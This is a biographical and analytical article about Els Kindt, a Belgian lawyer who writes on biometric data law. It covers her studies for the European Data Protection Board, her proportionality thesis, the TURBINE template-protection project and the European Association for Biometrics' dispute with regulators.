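# Els Kindt: career and work on the law of biometric data

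## Legal training, practice and university posts

Els Kindt is a Belgian lawyer and legal scholar who works on the law of biometric data, which covers the fingerprints, faces, voices and other bodily characteristics that machines use to recognise people. After about 15 years in commercial legal practice, she moved to research at KU Leuven in Belgium, where she wrote a doctoral thesis on biometrics and data protection. She published a book on the same subject in 2013. Since 2016 she has also been a visiting associate professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

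Biometric data trouble lawyers partly because a leaked fingerprint, unlike a leaked password, can't be replaced. Van der Veen and Kindt (2019), in *Biometrics challenges in the age of GDPR*, warn that the consequences of one leak may last a lifetime, and that the data can reveal gender, age, ethnicity and health conditions as well as identity. (Michiel van der Veen was then chief executive of the European Association for Biometrics, a non-profit whose members come from industry, government and research. The GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which has applied since May 2018.) They also warn that a state that centralises such data can use them to track its citizens. Kindt (2025) returns to tracking in *EU biometric data regulation*, noting that biometric technology can show which public places a person visits and whether that person went to a political protest. She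 regards the sensitive information as inherent in the gathering of biometric data, which makes the problem hard to solve through legislation. For example, a camera that takes a picture only to open a door still records skin colour and approximate age.

### How a biometric system recognises someone

A biometric system recognises people automatically from bodily or behavioural characteristics. At enrolment, a sensor captures an image or a recording, and software measures its distinctive features, such as the points where fingerprint ridges end or fork. The software stores the result as a template, a compact numerical record. When the person returns, the system captures the characteristic again, extracts a new template and compares it with the stored one.

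Two captures of the same finger are never identical, because pressure, angle and moisture change. The system therefore calculates how similar the two templates are and registers a match if the similarity is above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold admits more unauthorized people but rejects fewer authorized ones.

The comparison can be used for verification or identification. Verification, a one-to-one comparison, checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. Identification, a one-to-many comparison, searches a database to find out who a person is. *AI Act's ripple effect on biometric data* (Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues, 2024), a chapter that Kindt co-wrote, abbreviates the two as 1:1 and 1:N.

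For verification, the template can stay on a card or phone that the person carries, whereas identification needs a database of many people's templates. False matches also become more likely as that database grows. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, the risk is small at each verification attempt, but searching for one face among a million people would produce ten false matches on average.

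### From Linklaters to Leuven and Leiden

Kindt studied law and philosophy at KU Leuven and took an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, in the United States. According to the biography printed with the article she wrote with van der Veen, she then spent about 15 years in Brussels with Linklaters, an international law firm, working on information technology law. She moved to research after that, but her Leiden University staff profile still lists her as a lawyer at the Brussels Bar.

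Her academic base in Leuven has been the Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP). It was previously called the Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and ICT, according to the Brussels law firm Timelex's profile of a lawyer who once taught there. LEFIS's undated announcement *Advanced Master of Intellectual Property Rights* lists a master's programme that the older centre ran jointly with a Brussels Centre for Intellectual Property Rights. The researchportal.be entry *Research Unit KU Leuven Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP)* dates CiTiP as a research unit from 1 July 2014, but the centre traces its history to 1989 and held a thirtieth-anniversary conference in October 2019.

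In the same database, Kindt's membership of CiTiP also begins on 1 July 2014, but she was already working in Leuven by then. She had been teaching at the university since 2012, and Researchportal.be's *Els Kindt* lists a border-control project under her name from January 2013. The date almost certainly marks the start of the new unit rather than a new job for her.

CiTiP provides legal and ethical expertise to large research projects with engineers and other outside partners, in fields that include privacy, media law and e-health. Kindt also worked there on projects outside biometrics. One, from 2015 to 2017, dealt with the machine reading of patient records, and another, from 2017 to 2021, with building privacy rules into software engineering.

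Since 2012 she has taught European data protection and privacy law in KU Leuven's Brussels-based LL.M. programme in IT and IP law. She also teaches electronic contracts on the Brussels campus. In 2018 she commented on a European Court of Human Rights judgment about personal documents on employees' work computers. That year she and two colleagues also commented on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about who is responsible for the personal data that a fan page collects. She has also written about schools' online learning platforms.

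Kindt has been a visiting associate professor at eLaw, the Center for Law and Digital Technologies in Leiden University's law faculty, since September 2016. The Dutch version of her university profile describes her as a "guest lecturer and researcher."

Her current position in Leuven is less certain. The 2019 biography describes her as a postdoctoral researcher, and the undated Leiden profile as a senior researcher at CiTiP. The 2024 chapter with Sumer lists both universities, but the newsletter article of June 2025 lists only Leiden. That same month, Catherine Jasserand, a privacy scholar at Groningen who has worked with Kindt, told a summer school that Kindt led the Biometric Law Lab, a research group at CiTiP. The statement appears in Jasserand's slides, *The EU regulation on the use of biometrics in law enforcement* (2025), but their heading gives the date of a 2023 workshop, so the wording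 may be older than the talk. The evidence for a Leuven affiliation is strong up to 2024 but mixed after that.

### Advice to Belgian authorities

Kindt was a substitute member of the National Register committee of the Belgian Privacy Commission, the country's data protection authority at the time. The committee decided which bodies could have access to the National Register, Belgium's central population register. She had already published a note in 2012 on the Commission's recommendation about access to municipal population registers. The Leiden profile still lists the committee role as current, though Belgium replaced the Commission with a new Data Protection Authority in 2018.

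Kindt and four colleagues later wrote a short opinion for the justice committee of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives on a bill to amend the 2017 law that set up the new authority, according to Leiden University. In January 2019, she and Peggy Valcke, a co-author on several papers, spoke to the Flemish broadcaster VRT about how ready companies were for the GDPR, especially for requests from people to see their own data.

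### Two studies for the European Data Protection Board

Kindt did her larger advisory work for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The Board commissioned two legal studies on scientific research through Milieu, a Brussels consultancy. Kindt is listed as second author of one and first author of the other. The Board does not treat either study as its own position.

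Lalova, Kindt and colleagues finished *Study on the secondary use of personal data* in 2020, but the Board did not publish it until April 2025. "Secondary use" means using data collected for one purpose, such as treating a patient, for another, such as studying the disease. The GDPR normally restricts this under the principle of purpose limitation, but makes it easier for research. The Board wanted to know what counts as scientific research, what legal ground a researcher needs for reuse, and when researchers must tell people that their data are being reused.

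The study gathered less evidence than the Board had hoped for. The team sent a questionnaire mostly to academics and got answers for 18 of the 30 countries it wanted to cover. It did not check the answers with national authorities, and it could not approach every outside expert because the study was confidential. Lalova and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that the 18 countries may not represent the rest.

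They found no common approach. The GDPR does not define scientific research, and few of the countries had a general definition of their own. Some countries still required consent for research with health data, although the Board and the European Commission had taken a different view for clinical trials. Countries also disagreed on whether reusing data requires a new legal basis. The team concluded that reuse always needs a legal basis, but that it can be the one that covered the original collection.

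In one of their examples, physician A collects data from a patient during treatment, and physician B, who works in the same hospital but has no part in the treatment, wants the data for research. If the law treats the data as coming directly from the patient, B has to inform the patient. If it treats them as coming from another source, B can argue that informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. The authors thought it useful for hospitals to inform people in two steps, first telling all patients that research goes on there and then showing each patient, on the hospital's online portal, which studies use their data. They feared that the differences between countries would leave research participants with too little protection, or tempt companies to do their research wherever the rules were loosest. They asked the Board to write guidelines.

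*Study on the appropriate safeguards under Article 89(1) GDPR* (Kindt, Fontanillo López and colleagues, 2021) examined what 12 European countries required under that provision. Article 89(1) allows research with personal data subject to "appropriate safeguards" but gives little detail about what those are. This time the questionnaire went to the national data protection authorities, and all 12 replied, which makes this study better founded than the other, though it is narrower.

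The countries largely agreed on the broad types of safeguard. At least 11 required encryption, at least 11 required staff training, and at least ten wanted controls on who could open the data. They differed on how to publish results. Greece and Belgium relied on pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, while Italy, France and Poland wanted anonymisation, which is meant to make it impossible to trace anyone. A Greek and French team publishing one dataset would face both rules. Kindt and colleagues concluded that such differences multiply the work of cross-border research and may deter institutions from doing it. Some of their counts differ between the analysis and the table of recommendations. The number of countries that impose technical measures before publication is at least six in the analysis but eight in the table, while the number that give ethics committees a supervisory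 role drops from eight to five.

The two studies differ on who should choose the safeguards. In 2020 Lalova and colleagues found no conclusive answer, but thought the wording of Article 89(1) seemed to leave the choice to whoever is responsible for the data. A year later Kindt and colleagues argued that countries should set the safeguards in national law to make people's rights more secure, though they conceded that some countries might disagree. They did not settle how strict a common European standard should be. A stricter standard would protect people better but might discourage research.

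Both studies bear on biometrics, though it is not their main subject. Lalova and colleagues read Article 89(1) as a cascade: researchers should anonymise data if the research allows it, pseudonymise them if it does not, and rely on other security measures only when they need names or other direct identifiers. Kindt holds that biometric data cannot, in principle, be anonymised. If that is right, researchers who study faces or fingerprints cannot take the first step, and their work stays under the GDPR throughout. Italian law is already close to this view, since it forbids the dissemination of biometric data unless researchers have aggregated them so far that nobody can single out an individual.

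In April 2026, the EDPB (2026) adopted the guidelines on scientific research that the 2020 study had asked for and opened them for comment until 25 June. They set out six factors for deciding what counts as research, including a methodical approach, ethical standards and independence. Lalova and colleagues had proposed a looser description, based on ethical standards and the accepted methods of each field. The Board's position on reuse is close to theirs. It presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose but still expects researchers to make sure that the original legal basis suits the new use. The Board also explains how those responsible for the data can assess which safeguards are appropriate. This is closer to the 2020 reading than to the 2021 call for national laws, though the Board's guidelines could hardly have ordered countries to legislate.

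## The doctoral research: when is using biometric data proportionate?

Kindt's 975-page book *Privacy and Data Protection Issues of Biometric Applications* (2013) covers the subject of her doctorate. It is mainly about when the law should let private organisations, such as an employer that wants fingerprint readers on its doors, use biometrics. Data protection authorities usually decided this by applying the principle of proportionality, under which an interference with a right must suit a legitimate aim, be necessary for it and not be excessive. Kindt compared how the authorities of Belgium, France and the Netherlands applied the principle, and concluded that it was too unpredictable to work without more detailed legislation.

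The book has three parts. Part I explains how biometric systems work and how the law classifies their data, and includes Kindt's own proposed definition of biometric data. In its chapter *Biometric Data, Data Protection and the Right to Privacy*, she described the varying national approaches as an omen of diverging guidance. Part II covers the risks and the proportionality principle. Part III contains her recommendations, which end with a legal model for the private sector.

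### Two tests of proportionality

European law contains the proportionality requirement twice. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR has since replaced, required organisations to process personal data lawfully and required the data to be adequate, relevant and not excessive for a specified purpose.

The other test comes from human rights law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and allows interference only on certain conditions. *A First Attempt at Regulating Biometric Data in the European Union* (Kindt, 2023) sets these out as three steps. There must be a law that people can consult and that is certain enough to rely on. The interference must pursue a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary in a democratic society, which means that it must answer a pressing social need, be supported by relevant and sufficient reasons, and as a whole be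 proportionate to the aim.

The data protection test mostly takes the organisation's purpose as given. A company that wants to know who opened each door can easily show that fingerprints are relevant to that purpose. Under the human rights test, it also has to show that the purpose is important enough to justify the intrusion. The legal scholar Serge Gutwirth had made a similar distinction in 1993 between the "internal" necessity of processing data and its "external" proportionality. In the chapter *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Proportionality Principle for Biometric Applications*, Kindt agreed that both checks were needed but did not adopt Gutwirth's terms.

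### The argument for legislation

Kindt starts from the claim that every biometric system should pass both tests, even one run by a private company. This is the most contestable step in her argument. Under traditional legal doctrine, the Convention protects people only against the state, though a growing number of scholars also apply it between private parties, according to *Biometrics in identity management*, a report from FIDIS, an earlier EU research project.

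Kindt sided with those scholars. She cited cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had held a state responsible for failing to protect one private person from another. In one, somebody had placed a dating advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Some lawyers would read such cases as binding only the state, but Kindt thought this reading did not fully respect human rights as core values of a democratic society. Even if the narrower reading is correct, her conclusion partly holds, because a state that must protect people from companies may well need to legislate.

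She then argued that the authorities often skipped one of the tests. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, had issued standard authorisations for common types of system, such as hand readers in school canteens. These set conditions on purpose, storage and security, but did not mention a pressing need. Their technical rules required little more than storing a template instead of an image. The Belgian authority discussed proportionality at length in a 2008 opinion, but Kindt found that it confused the terms for lawfulness and legitimacy, partly because of bad translation.

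Kindt thought that, as a result, nobody could predict what an authority would decide. Companies reported getting different answers when they tried to install the same system in several countries, although she conceded that most of these cases were undocumented. The lack of criteria also gave the authorities a good deal of political discretion. The CNIL itself had acknowledged that proportionality draws on both legality and expediency. Kindt therefore wanted legislators to set the safeguards. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2011) had already asked for specific laws because it considered the existing framework vague.

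### How inconsistent were the authorities?

Kindt's French evidence includes two decisions from 2000 on systems that stored fingerprints centrally. The CNIL rejected one and approved the other, taking into account that the operator of the approved system would encrypt the data and split the database. Kindt still regarded the results as conflicting, but encryption and a split database reduce the damage from a leak. Unless the rejected applicant had offered the same protection, the CNIL had a reason to treat the two systems differently.

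Her criticism of the CNIL's 2007 guidance is more convincing. The guidance allowed central fingerprint storage only for a strong security need that went beyond the organisation's own interests. But its examples included both the sensitive areas of a nuclear plant and a room in the offices of an intellectual property adviser. Kindt thought putting the two on the same level weakened the criterion.

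Gayrel (2016), in *The principle of proportionality applied to biometrics in France*, offers an independent check. Between 2005 and 2014, organisations notified the CNIL of about 4,850 biometric systems. Most fitted a standard authorisation, but 458 led to individual decisions, of which 101 were refusals. Gayrel analysed all 458 and found the CNIL "quite consistent." For example, it approved fingerprint readers for a hospital's operating rooms but refused them to another hospital that also wanted to cover cloakrooms and recovery rooms. It also refused a central fingerprint database to guard the offices of a large company's chief executive. It approved all 59 requests from employers who wanted to control access to work computers and kept the biometric data on a device held by the employee.

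There were exceptions. On 21 September 2011, the CNIL decided two requests to protect computer servers with fingerprints stored in a reader. It refused a data processing centre's request because the centre had not shown a major stake beyond its own interests. It approved the request of a small company that made biometric systems, citing the company's strong technical security, and did not discuss the stake. Gayrel thought it unfortunate that the CNIL had dropped its own criterion.

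For France, Gayrel's review is better evidence than Kindt's selected examples, since it covers every individual decision in a decade. But the conflicting French decisions Kindt cited date from 2000 and 2004, just before that decade, so Kindt and Gayrel may both be right. The CNIL probably became more predictable as it worked out its criteria. That supports Kindt's view that clear criteria help, but suggests that parliament need not set them.

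However, national criteria can't remove differences between countries. In 2006 the CNIL issued a standard authorisation that let employers use hand measurements to record working hours. In the Belgian chapter of *The privacy legal framework for biometrics* (listed under Sprokkereef and Cehajic, 2009), Kindt recounts that the Belgian authority, at about the same time, considered biometrics disproportionate for that purpose because of the intrusion. The CNIL changed its position in 2012, after unions and employers' associations had agreed that such systems would damage trust at work. It refused all 29 requests it received over the next two years.

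### Discopas under both tests

Kindt also compared a Dutch and a Belgian decision on access control. In 2001 the Dutch authority gave an opinion on Discopas, a biometric system for nightlife and sports venues. It accepted that operators generally have a legitimate interest in collecting data about visitors to keep order. It ruled out using the biometric data for marketing, but did not require operators to limit central storage to troublemakers. The Belgian authority refused a system that seemed similar.

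Under the data protection test, the Dutch position is defensible. The purpose is clear, and templates of barred visitors are relevant to it because staff need to recognise those people at the door. Templates of every visitor are harder to justify. They might help identify someone after a fight, but most visitors will never start one. A venue that stored only the templates of barred people would have a good chance of passing the test.

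The human rights test is harder to pass. Keeping order is a legitimate aim, but a general data protection statute that doesn't mention biometrics is a weak legal basis for the interference. To establish a pressing social need, the operator would have to show that the venue had already had trouble. Kindt pointed out that the Dutch authority had not asked for evidence of earlier incidents. The operator would also have to explain why door staff with an ordinary list of names could not do the job. Keeping a database of all visitors also treats everyone as a suspect. Kindt thought a venue could avoid this by storing only the data of people who had disturbed order and telling them it had done so.

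Discopas is therefore a good example of why the choice of test matters. It is weaker evidence that the two countries disagreed, because Kindt herself called the systems only "seemingly similar," and the Dutch opinion left unclear how far operators would search the data of all visitors. The Dutch authority does seem to have departed from its own earlier advice. According to Sprokkereef and Cehajic, it published a report in 1999 recommending that, as a rule, templates should not be stored centrally.

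### What the law should require

Kindt wanted legislation to limit the collection and storage of biometric data. Where possible, the template should stay on a card or other object that the person controls, instead of in a central database. Organisations should use protected templates, which they can revoke and replace after a leak. If they rely on consent, they should have to offer another way to enter, since people who can't enter without giving a fingerprint have no real choice.

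These safeguards could change the result of the human rights test. If a gym compares a member's finger with a protected template on the member's own card, Kindt thinks the system might not interfere with fundamental rights at all, in which case it needs no special law. An organisation that can't work within the safeguards, perhaps because it needs a database to protect other people, would need a law that defines the legitimate aim.

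She accepted that some of these aims could be important enough to justify using biometric data without consent. If incidents at a nuclear plant had shown that ordinary access control was too weak, biometric checks for certain areas might be in the substantial public interest. The law could also allow facial recognition for a limited time in particular circumstances.

### The case for an open principle

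An open principle can adapt to technology that legislators did not foresee, and Kindt counted this among its strengths. She quoted Peter Hustinx, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who said in 2005 that the authorities' work allowed Europe to deal flexibly with competing interests and new developments.

In France, for example, the CNIL was for years stricter about fingerprints than about veins or hand shape, because people leave fingerprints on things they touch. But contactless readers and online photographs made it easier to capture other characteristics without a person's knowledge, and the CNIL abandoned the distinction in mid-2013. If the distinction had been in a statute, Parliament would have had to amend it. Kindt had warned that whether characteristics can be captured covertly depends on the state of the technology, a point Gayrel notes with approval.

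A strict law can also forbid harmless or useful systems. In May 2014 the French Senate adopted a bill that would have limited private biometrics to cases of "strict security necessity." Gayrel was glad that legislators were taking responsibility but thought the bill too prescriptive. It would have outlawed hand readers in school canteens even where pupils and parents consented. It would probably also have ended the palm-vein checks on candidates for an international business school exam. The CNIL had allowed these checks in 2009, after the organisers reported that six impostors had sat the exam for 186 people.

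Kindt's proposals are less open to this objection than the Senate's bill, because they deal largely with how organisations store and protect the data. They would still need regular updating, since a required technical measure can become obsolete too.

### Reception and later rules

S. V. Nagaraj reviewed the book for *Computing Reviews* in July 2014, calling it "well written and exhaustive" and recommending it to people preparing legislation on biometrics and privacy. Gayrel drew on it in discussing the dangers of central storage and the difference between verification and identification.

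Legislators followed Kindt's advice only in part. France already had a special regime when the book came out, and had required the CNIL's authorisation for private biometric systems since 2004. In January 2019 the CNIL adopted rules on employers' use of biometrics to control access to premises, devices and applications, and made a risk assessment compulsory. Belgium had no specific provisions for private uses in 2009. Kindt's later survey of EU law mentions national rules in France and the Netherlands but none in Belgium, which suggests but does not prove that little had changed there.

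Article 29 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR, passed in May 2018, allows organisations to process biometric data if this is necessary for authentication or security. AKD's *The Dutch GDPR Implementation Act and the use of biometric data* explains that they must still show that the processing is proportionate. The government's explanatory memorandum contrasts a nuclear power plant, where biometric access control may be necessary, with a car repair garage, where it probably is not.

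That left most of the decision to the courts and the authority. According to van Dam, an Amsterdam court ruled against the shoe chain Manfield, which had used fingerprints to control access to its tills, and the department store chain HEMA gave up a similar plan at the end of 2019. That December, the authority fined another company €725,000 for taking employees' fingerprints. It held that biometrics would rarely be necessary because good alternatives exist, as the employment law firm Littler reports.

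The outcomes have been fairly consistent, but they come from a strict reading of "necessary" rather than from the statutory safeguards Kindt had asked for. In 2021, the Dutch article *Beter beschermd tegen biometrie* ("Better protected against biometrics") still called for more statutory protection. It proposed banning the use of biometric data to identify people in public spaces and requiring a licence where verification might be appropriate.

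## EU research projects and the European Association for Biometrics

Kindt gained her expertise in biometrics by working with technical experts and policymakers on research projects, most of them funded by the European Commission, according to the biography printed with van der Veen and Kindt. In such a project, companies, universities and public bodies work together for several years to build or study something. The lawyer turns general legal rules into requirements that an engineer can work with. For example, the rule against collecting excessive data might become a requirement that the system delete each fingerprint image once it has made a template. The lawyer may also draft consent forms, contact data protection authorities before a trial and recommend changes to the law.

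### FIDIS and the law of six countries

FIDIS, a network of 24 universities, companies and public bodies, studied identity in the information society between 2004 and 2009. Kindt and Lorenz Müller of AxSionics, a Swiss company, edited its 2009 report on biometrics and privacy law. Tilburg University lists the report under Sprokkereef and Cehajic, who contributed the German and British chapters, but Kindt wrote or co-wrote more than half of it. She proposed the structure in January 2008, wrote the Belgian chapter and most of the French one, and drafted the conclusions with Jos Dumortier, a colleague at Leuven.

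The report covers Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In several of these countries, the authorities opposed central databases of biometric data and preferred storage on a card, but the Netherlands and the United Kingdom tended to favour central databases for government identity schemes. The contributors concluded that organisations received little clear guidance. They called for legislation on central storage that would also cover transparency and the errors biometric systems make. This was an early version of the argument in Kindt's 2013 book. The contributors acknowledged that six countries were a limited sample.

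An earlier FIDIS report had suggested deciding which types of application need identification and which need only verification, as a first step towards clearer rules. It cited a 2005 Council of Europe text: "Verification problems should not be solved by identification solutions."

### TURBINE and protected templates

TURBINE, which ran from 2008 to 2011, tried to build a fingerprint system around this kind of restraint. The EU contributed €6.35 million, according to *Putting privacy at the heart of biometric systems*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The French biometrics company Sagem Sécurité coordinated the project, and its partners included Philips, the Swedish company Precise Biometrics and KU Leuven.

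*Pseudo Identities based on Fingerprint Characteristics* (Delvaux, Chabanne and colleagues, 2008), which Kindt co-wrote, set out the project's aims. People could use one finger to create separate "pseudo-identities" for different services, and could cancel any of them. Compliance with privacy law was one of eight objectives, and the law also shaped some of the technical ones. The team planned to test very small fingerprint templates, for instance, because proportionality suggests that a template should contain no more data than the application's security requires.

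Kindt also co-wrote *A Reference Architecture for Biometric Template Protection based on Pseudo Identities* (2008) with Breebaart, Busch and one other colleague. The paper calls a template protected if it meets three conditions: nobody can recover the original fingerprint, or private information such as health data, from it; nobody can use it to link a person's records within or across databases; and it serves only one predefined purpose or application. The paper also requires that an operator be able to revoke a protected template and make a new, independent one from the same finger.

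Suppose a bank enrols a customer in such a system. The software extracts features from an image of the customer's finger, and an encoder turns them into a pseudo-identity and some auxiliary data, which together form the protected template. The system stores both and destroys the image and the features. When the customer returns, the system combines a new reading of the finger with the auxiliary data to produce a second pseudo-identity. In the main version of the design, it accepts the customer only if the two pseudo-identities are identical.

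The difficulty is that two readings of a finger never are. Breebaart and colleagues listed eight methods of template protection, and one of the oldest, fuzzy commitment, solves the problem with error correction. A toy version works like this:

1. The finger's features are 10110. The bank's system picks a random secret digit, say 1, and writes it five times: 11111.
2. The two strings differ in the second and fifth places. The system stores those places as the auxiliary data.
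3. It also stores a hash of the secret, a code that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. This is the pseudo-identity.
4. At the next visit the sensor makes one error and reads 10100. The system flips the second and fifth digits and gets 11101. Most of the digits are 1, so it recovers the secret, and the hashes match.
5. A stranger's finger reads 01001. Flipping the same two digits gives 00000, which is the wrong secret.

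A real system uses a long secret, since anyone could guess a single digit. A health insurer that enrols the same finger would pick its own secret and so get a different pseudo-identity. If thieves copied the bank's template, the bank could delete it and enrol the customer again with a new secret.

The toy version also shows why linking is hard to prevent. If the insurer's secret were 0, its auxiliary data would list the first, third and fourth places, exactly the ones missing from the bank's list. Anyone who stole both records would have a strong clue that they came from the same finger. A scheme like this therefore needs further protection. The design of Breebaart and colleagues lets the operator mix in a password or a secret belonging to the service, or keep the pseudo-identity in a database and the auxiliary data on the customer's card.

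Delvaux and colleagues promised that nobody would have to trade security against privacy, while Breebaart and colleagues expected protected templates to be somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones and thought this acceptable if privacy gained enough. The second prediction was safer, because the error correction has to work with noisy readings.

### What the design left to the law

In *Privacy by design*, a talk at a summer school in Nice, Kindt (2009) matched the features of TURBINE to legal risks. Revocable templates reduced the harm from theft. Deleting the original image helped keep out sensitive information, such as signs of illness. Separate pseudo-identities made it harder to link databases or reuse the data for another purpose. Her example of the risk of reuse was Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints.

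She also listed problems that the design did not solve. If a central database held people's faces or fingerprints, the technology could not stop someone from capturing those characteristics at a distance and searching for a match. Travellers with EU passports had no control over what happened to their passport data in the United States. Biometric systems would still make mistakes, so people needed a free way to appeal. Kindt thought some of these problems called for legislation, such as a ban on covert collection.

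Kindt (2010) argued in *The Use of Privacy Enhancing Technologies for Biometric Systems* that building privacy into a system should help it pass a proportionality review. She later developed this argument in her proposals for legislation.

The TURBINE team asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. It was the Supervisor's first opinion on an EU research project, and it was favourable (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2011). The Supervisor noted that the team had written a detailed document of legal requirements in the first months, together with the technical ones, and welcomed ten best practices that the project had drawn up, the first being that biometric data should be used only for verification. The Supervisor did not say who wrote the practices, but they overlap heavily with the list Kindt had presented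 in Nice.

On the main legal question, the Supervisor held that a pseudo-identity is still personal data. It does not reveal the fingerprint, but only one person's finger can produce it, and the system may store that person's name alongside it. Data protection law therefore still applied. The project's coordinator, Nicolas Delvaux, was less careful when he told CORDIS that if two banks merged, the new bank could not discover without the customer's consent that one person had an account at each. That may be true of the fingerprint data, but banks also hold their customers' names, which could link the accounts.

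The team tested the technology at Thessaloniki airport, where staff volunteers used a smart card and a fingerprint to enter restricted areas. The Greek data protection authority allowed the trial but did not let the team keep the original fingerprint images for extra performance tests. The airport left its existing access controls running in case the new ones failed. In a second demonstration, pharmacists used the system to sign electronic prescriptions in a mock pharmacy in Germany.

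The Supervisor had two reservations. The best practices did not require operators to set a precise level of accuracy, although the project had set one. The team had also tested its software on a public fingerprint database from Italy, and the Supervisor could not establish whether the prints had been collected lawfully.

### Border gates, false photographs and the Biometric Law Lab

Kindt also worked on FIDELITY, which dealt with electronic passports and further developed template protection, and on EKSISTENZ, which dealt with identity theft. In early 2019 she was working on VICTORIA, a project on video analysis for police investigations.

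FastPass, another of her projects, developed automated border gates between 2013 and 2017. Such a gate normally performs verification, which means it compares a traveller only with the photograph in their own passport. Kindt finds this use of biometrics the easiest to justify. But if someone obtains a passport with a photograph that blends two people's faces, both people may be able to pass the gate. Kindt later worked on iMARS, which looked for ways to detect such manipulated images.

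At CiTiP, Kindt founded the Biometric Law Lab, which hosted doctoral and postdoctoral research. Its best-documented project is DATAFACE, which Catherine Jasserand carried out there on an EU postdoctoral fellowship, according to IViR's *C.A. Jasserand*. Jasserand had just written a doctoral thesis in Groningen on police reuse of biometric data. DATAFACE dealt with facial recognition in public places. CORDIS's *Close Up* gives the project's budget as €267,480 and its aim as defining which uses are legitimate and proportionate, based on trends in France, the United Kingdom, the United States and China.

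The lab also took part in TReSPAsS and PriMa, two EU networks that trained doctoral students in biometrics and privacy. A thesis project close to Kindt's interests began in September 2020. The researcher was to catalogue the risks of biometric data and assess the technical measures against them, so that organisations and authorities could use the catalogue in legally required impact assessments. The project's entry on researchportal.be, *Catalogue of Risks of Biometric Data use*, does not name the student or the lab, so its connection to the lab is likely but not confirmed.

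### The European Association for Biometrics

Projects like these end after a few years, but the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) is a permanent organisation that brings together many of the same people from industry, government and research. It runs conferences, gives advice and publishes position papers. It says it promotes the responsible use of digital identity systems, so it is not neutral on whether society should use them at all.

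The EAB appointed Kindt to its board in September 2018, four months after the GDPR began to apply. Privacy was one of four priorities in its new strategy, along with migration, digital identity and inclusion. According to *Privacy expert Dr. Els Kindt joins EAB board*, on the trade news site Biometric Update, she brought expertise in privacy, while other specialists covered technical standards and border control. On 9 November she was due to chair a seminar in Leuven on biometric data and the GDPR, which the EAB organised with KU Leuven and the University of Kent. Biometric Update's *EAB announces Biometric Data and the GDPR seminar* described the seminar as a first step towards identifying the obstacles and opportunities in protecting people's privacy.

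She continued the subject in a January 2019 article with Michiel van der Veen, who had worked on TURBINE and founded a company that made privacy-friendly biometrics. They told organisations that collecting biometric data for any purpose would inevitably require a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. They listed nine signs of high risk and wrote that one was enough to trigger the duty. That overstates the rule, since the European authorities' guidelines treat two as the usual threshold. But a fingerprint lock at work would often meet that threshold, because it uses sensitive data and the people concerned are employees.

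Kindt had left the board by 19 September 2023, when a list published by the EAB (2023) named six other people. They included employees of two biometrics companies, HID Global and Innovatrics, and the chair came from Norway's National Police Directorate. The EAB also published a position paper on Schengen travel that year.

### The dispute over "misunderstandings"

In June 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor and the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, published a paper for the general public on 14 "misunderstandings" about biometrics. EAB members discussed a response at an online meeting on 20 July (EAB, 2020), and the association published it in August as *Misunderstandings in Misunderstandings on Biometrics* (Busch, Czajka and colleagues, 2020). Kindt was one of its 15 authors.

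They agreed with the regulators on many points, including that researchers had reconstructed fingerprints, irises and faces from ordinary templates. Their main complaint was that the regulators had described the dangers but left out the countermeasures.

The sharpest disagreement was over the regulators' comparison of using biometrics in several systems to using the same password everywhere. According to Biometric Update's *Spanish data protection regulator targets 14 misconceptions about biometrics in technical note*, they argued that someone who broke into one system could use the data in the others. Busch and colleagues replied that the comparison ignored template protection. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24745, already called for independent templates in different applications. The group also reminded the Supervisor of the favourable opinion on TURBINE. Three of them, Busch, Kindt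 and Raymond Veldhuis, had worked on that project. They therefore knew the technology well, but were also defending their own work.

Their answer works for stolen templates. But if someone lifts a fingerprint from a glass and makes a convincing copy, the copy could produce the right pseudo-identity in every system that uses that finger. The comparison with a password then holds, and the operator has to rely on sensors that detect fakes. Busch and colleagues wrote that modern border gates could detect a printed photograph or a face on a screen, but conceded that some cheap phones could not.

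They were also inconsistent about how well template protection works. In one place they wrote that it could guarantee irreversible, unlinkable and renewable templates. In another they said it could do so "to a greater degree if not fully," and in a third that some published methods were not secure enough.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, by then Supervisor, raised a more practical doubt that October. In *The State of Biometrics*, Wiewiórowski (2020) welcomed the ISO standard and the work of TURBINE, but was unsure how many designers followed the standard nine years after its publication. He cited Biostar 2, a commercial security system. In 2019 researchers had found its database of 28 million records, including fingerprint and facial recognition data, unprotected and mostly unencrypted. One bad case does not show what most companies do, but it shows why the regulators were describing the systems people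 actually encounter, while the EAB was describing what a well-designed system could do.

The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. The regulators warned that biometrics cannot always tell two people apart and do not suit everyone. Busch and colleagues recommended combining several characteristics, since an iris scan can distinguish identical twins whose faces a machine cannot tell apart, and a person without usable fingerprints can use another characteristic. They cited India's national identity system, which had collected faces, irises and fingerprints from nearly the entire population. Wiewiórowski accepted that combining characteristics could be more accurate and secure, but said that collecting more biometric data also increases the risk to people's rights. The Indian example is odd in a paper Kindt co-authored, since she had spent years arguing against large central databases.

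The reply was weakest on function creep, the gradual use of data for new purposes. Busch and colleagues argued that Article 13(3) of the GDPR clearly limits an organisation to the original purpose, which would make function creep unlawful. But the passage they quoted only requires an organisation to inform people before it uses their data for something else. Article 5 does restrict new purposes, but it allows those compatible with the original one. Kindt had wanted technical safeguards because a legal restriction does not make misuse impossible.

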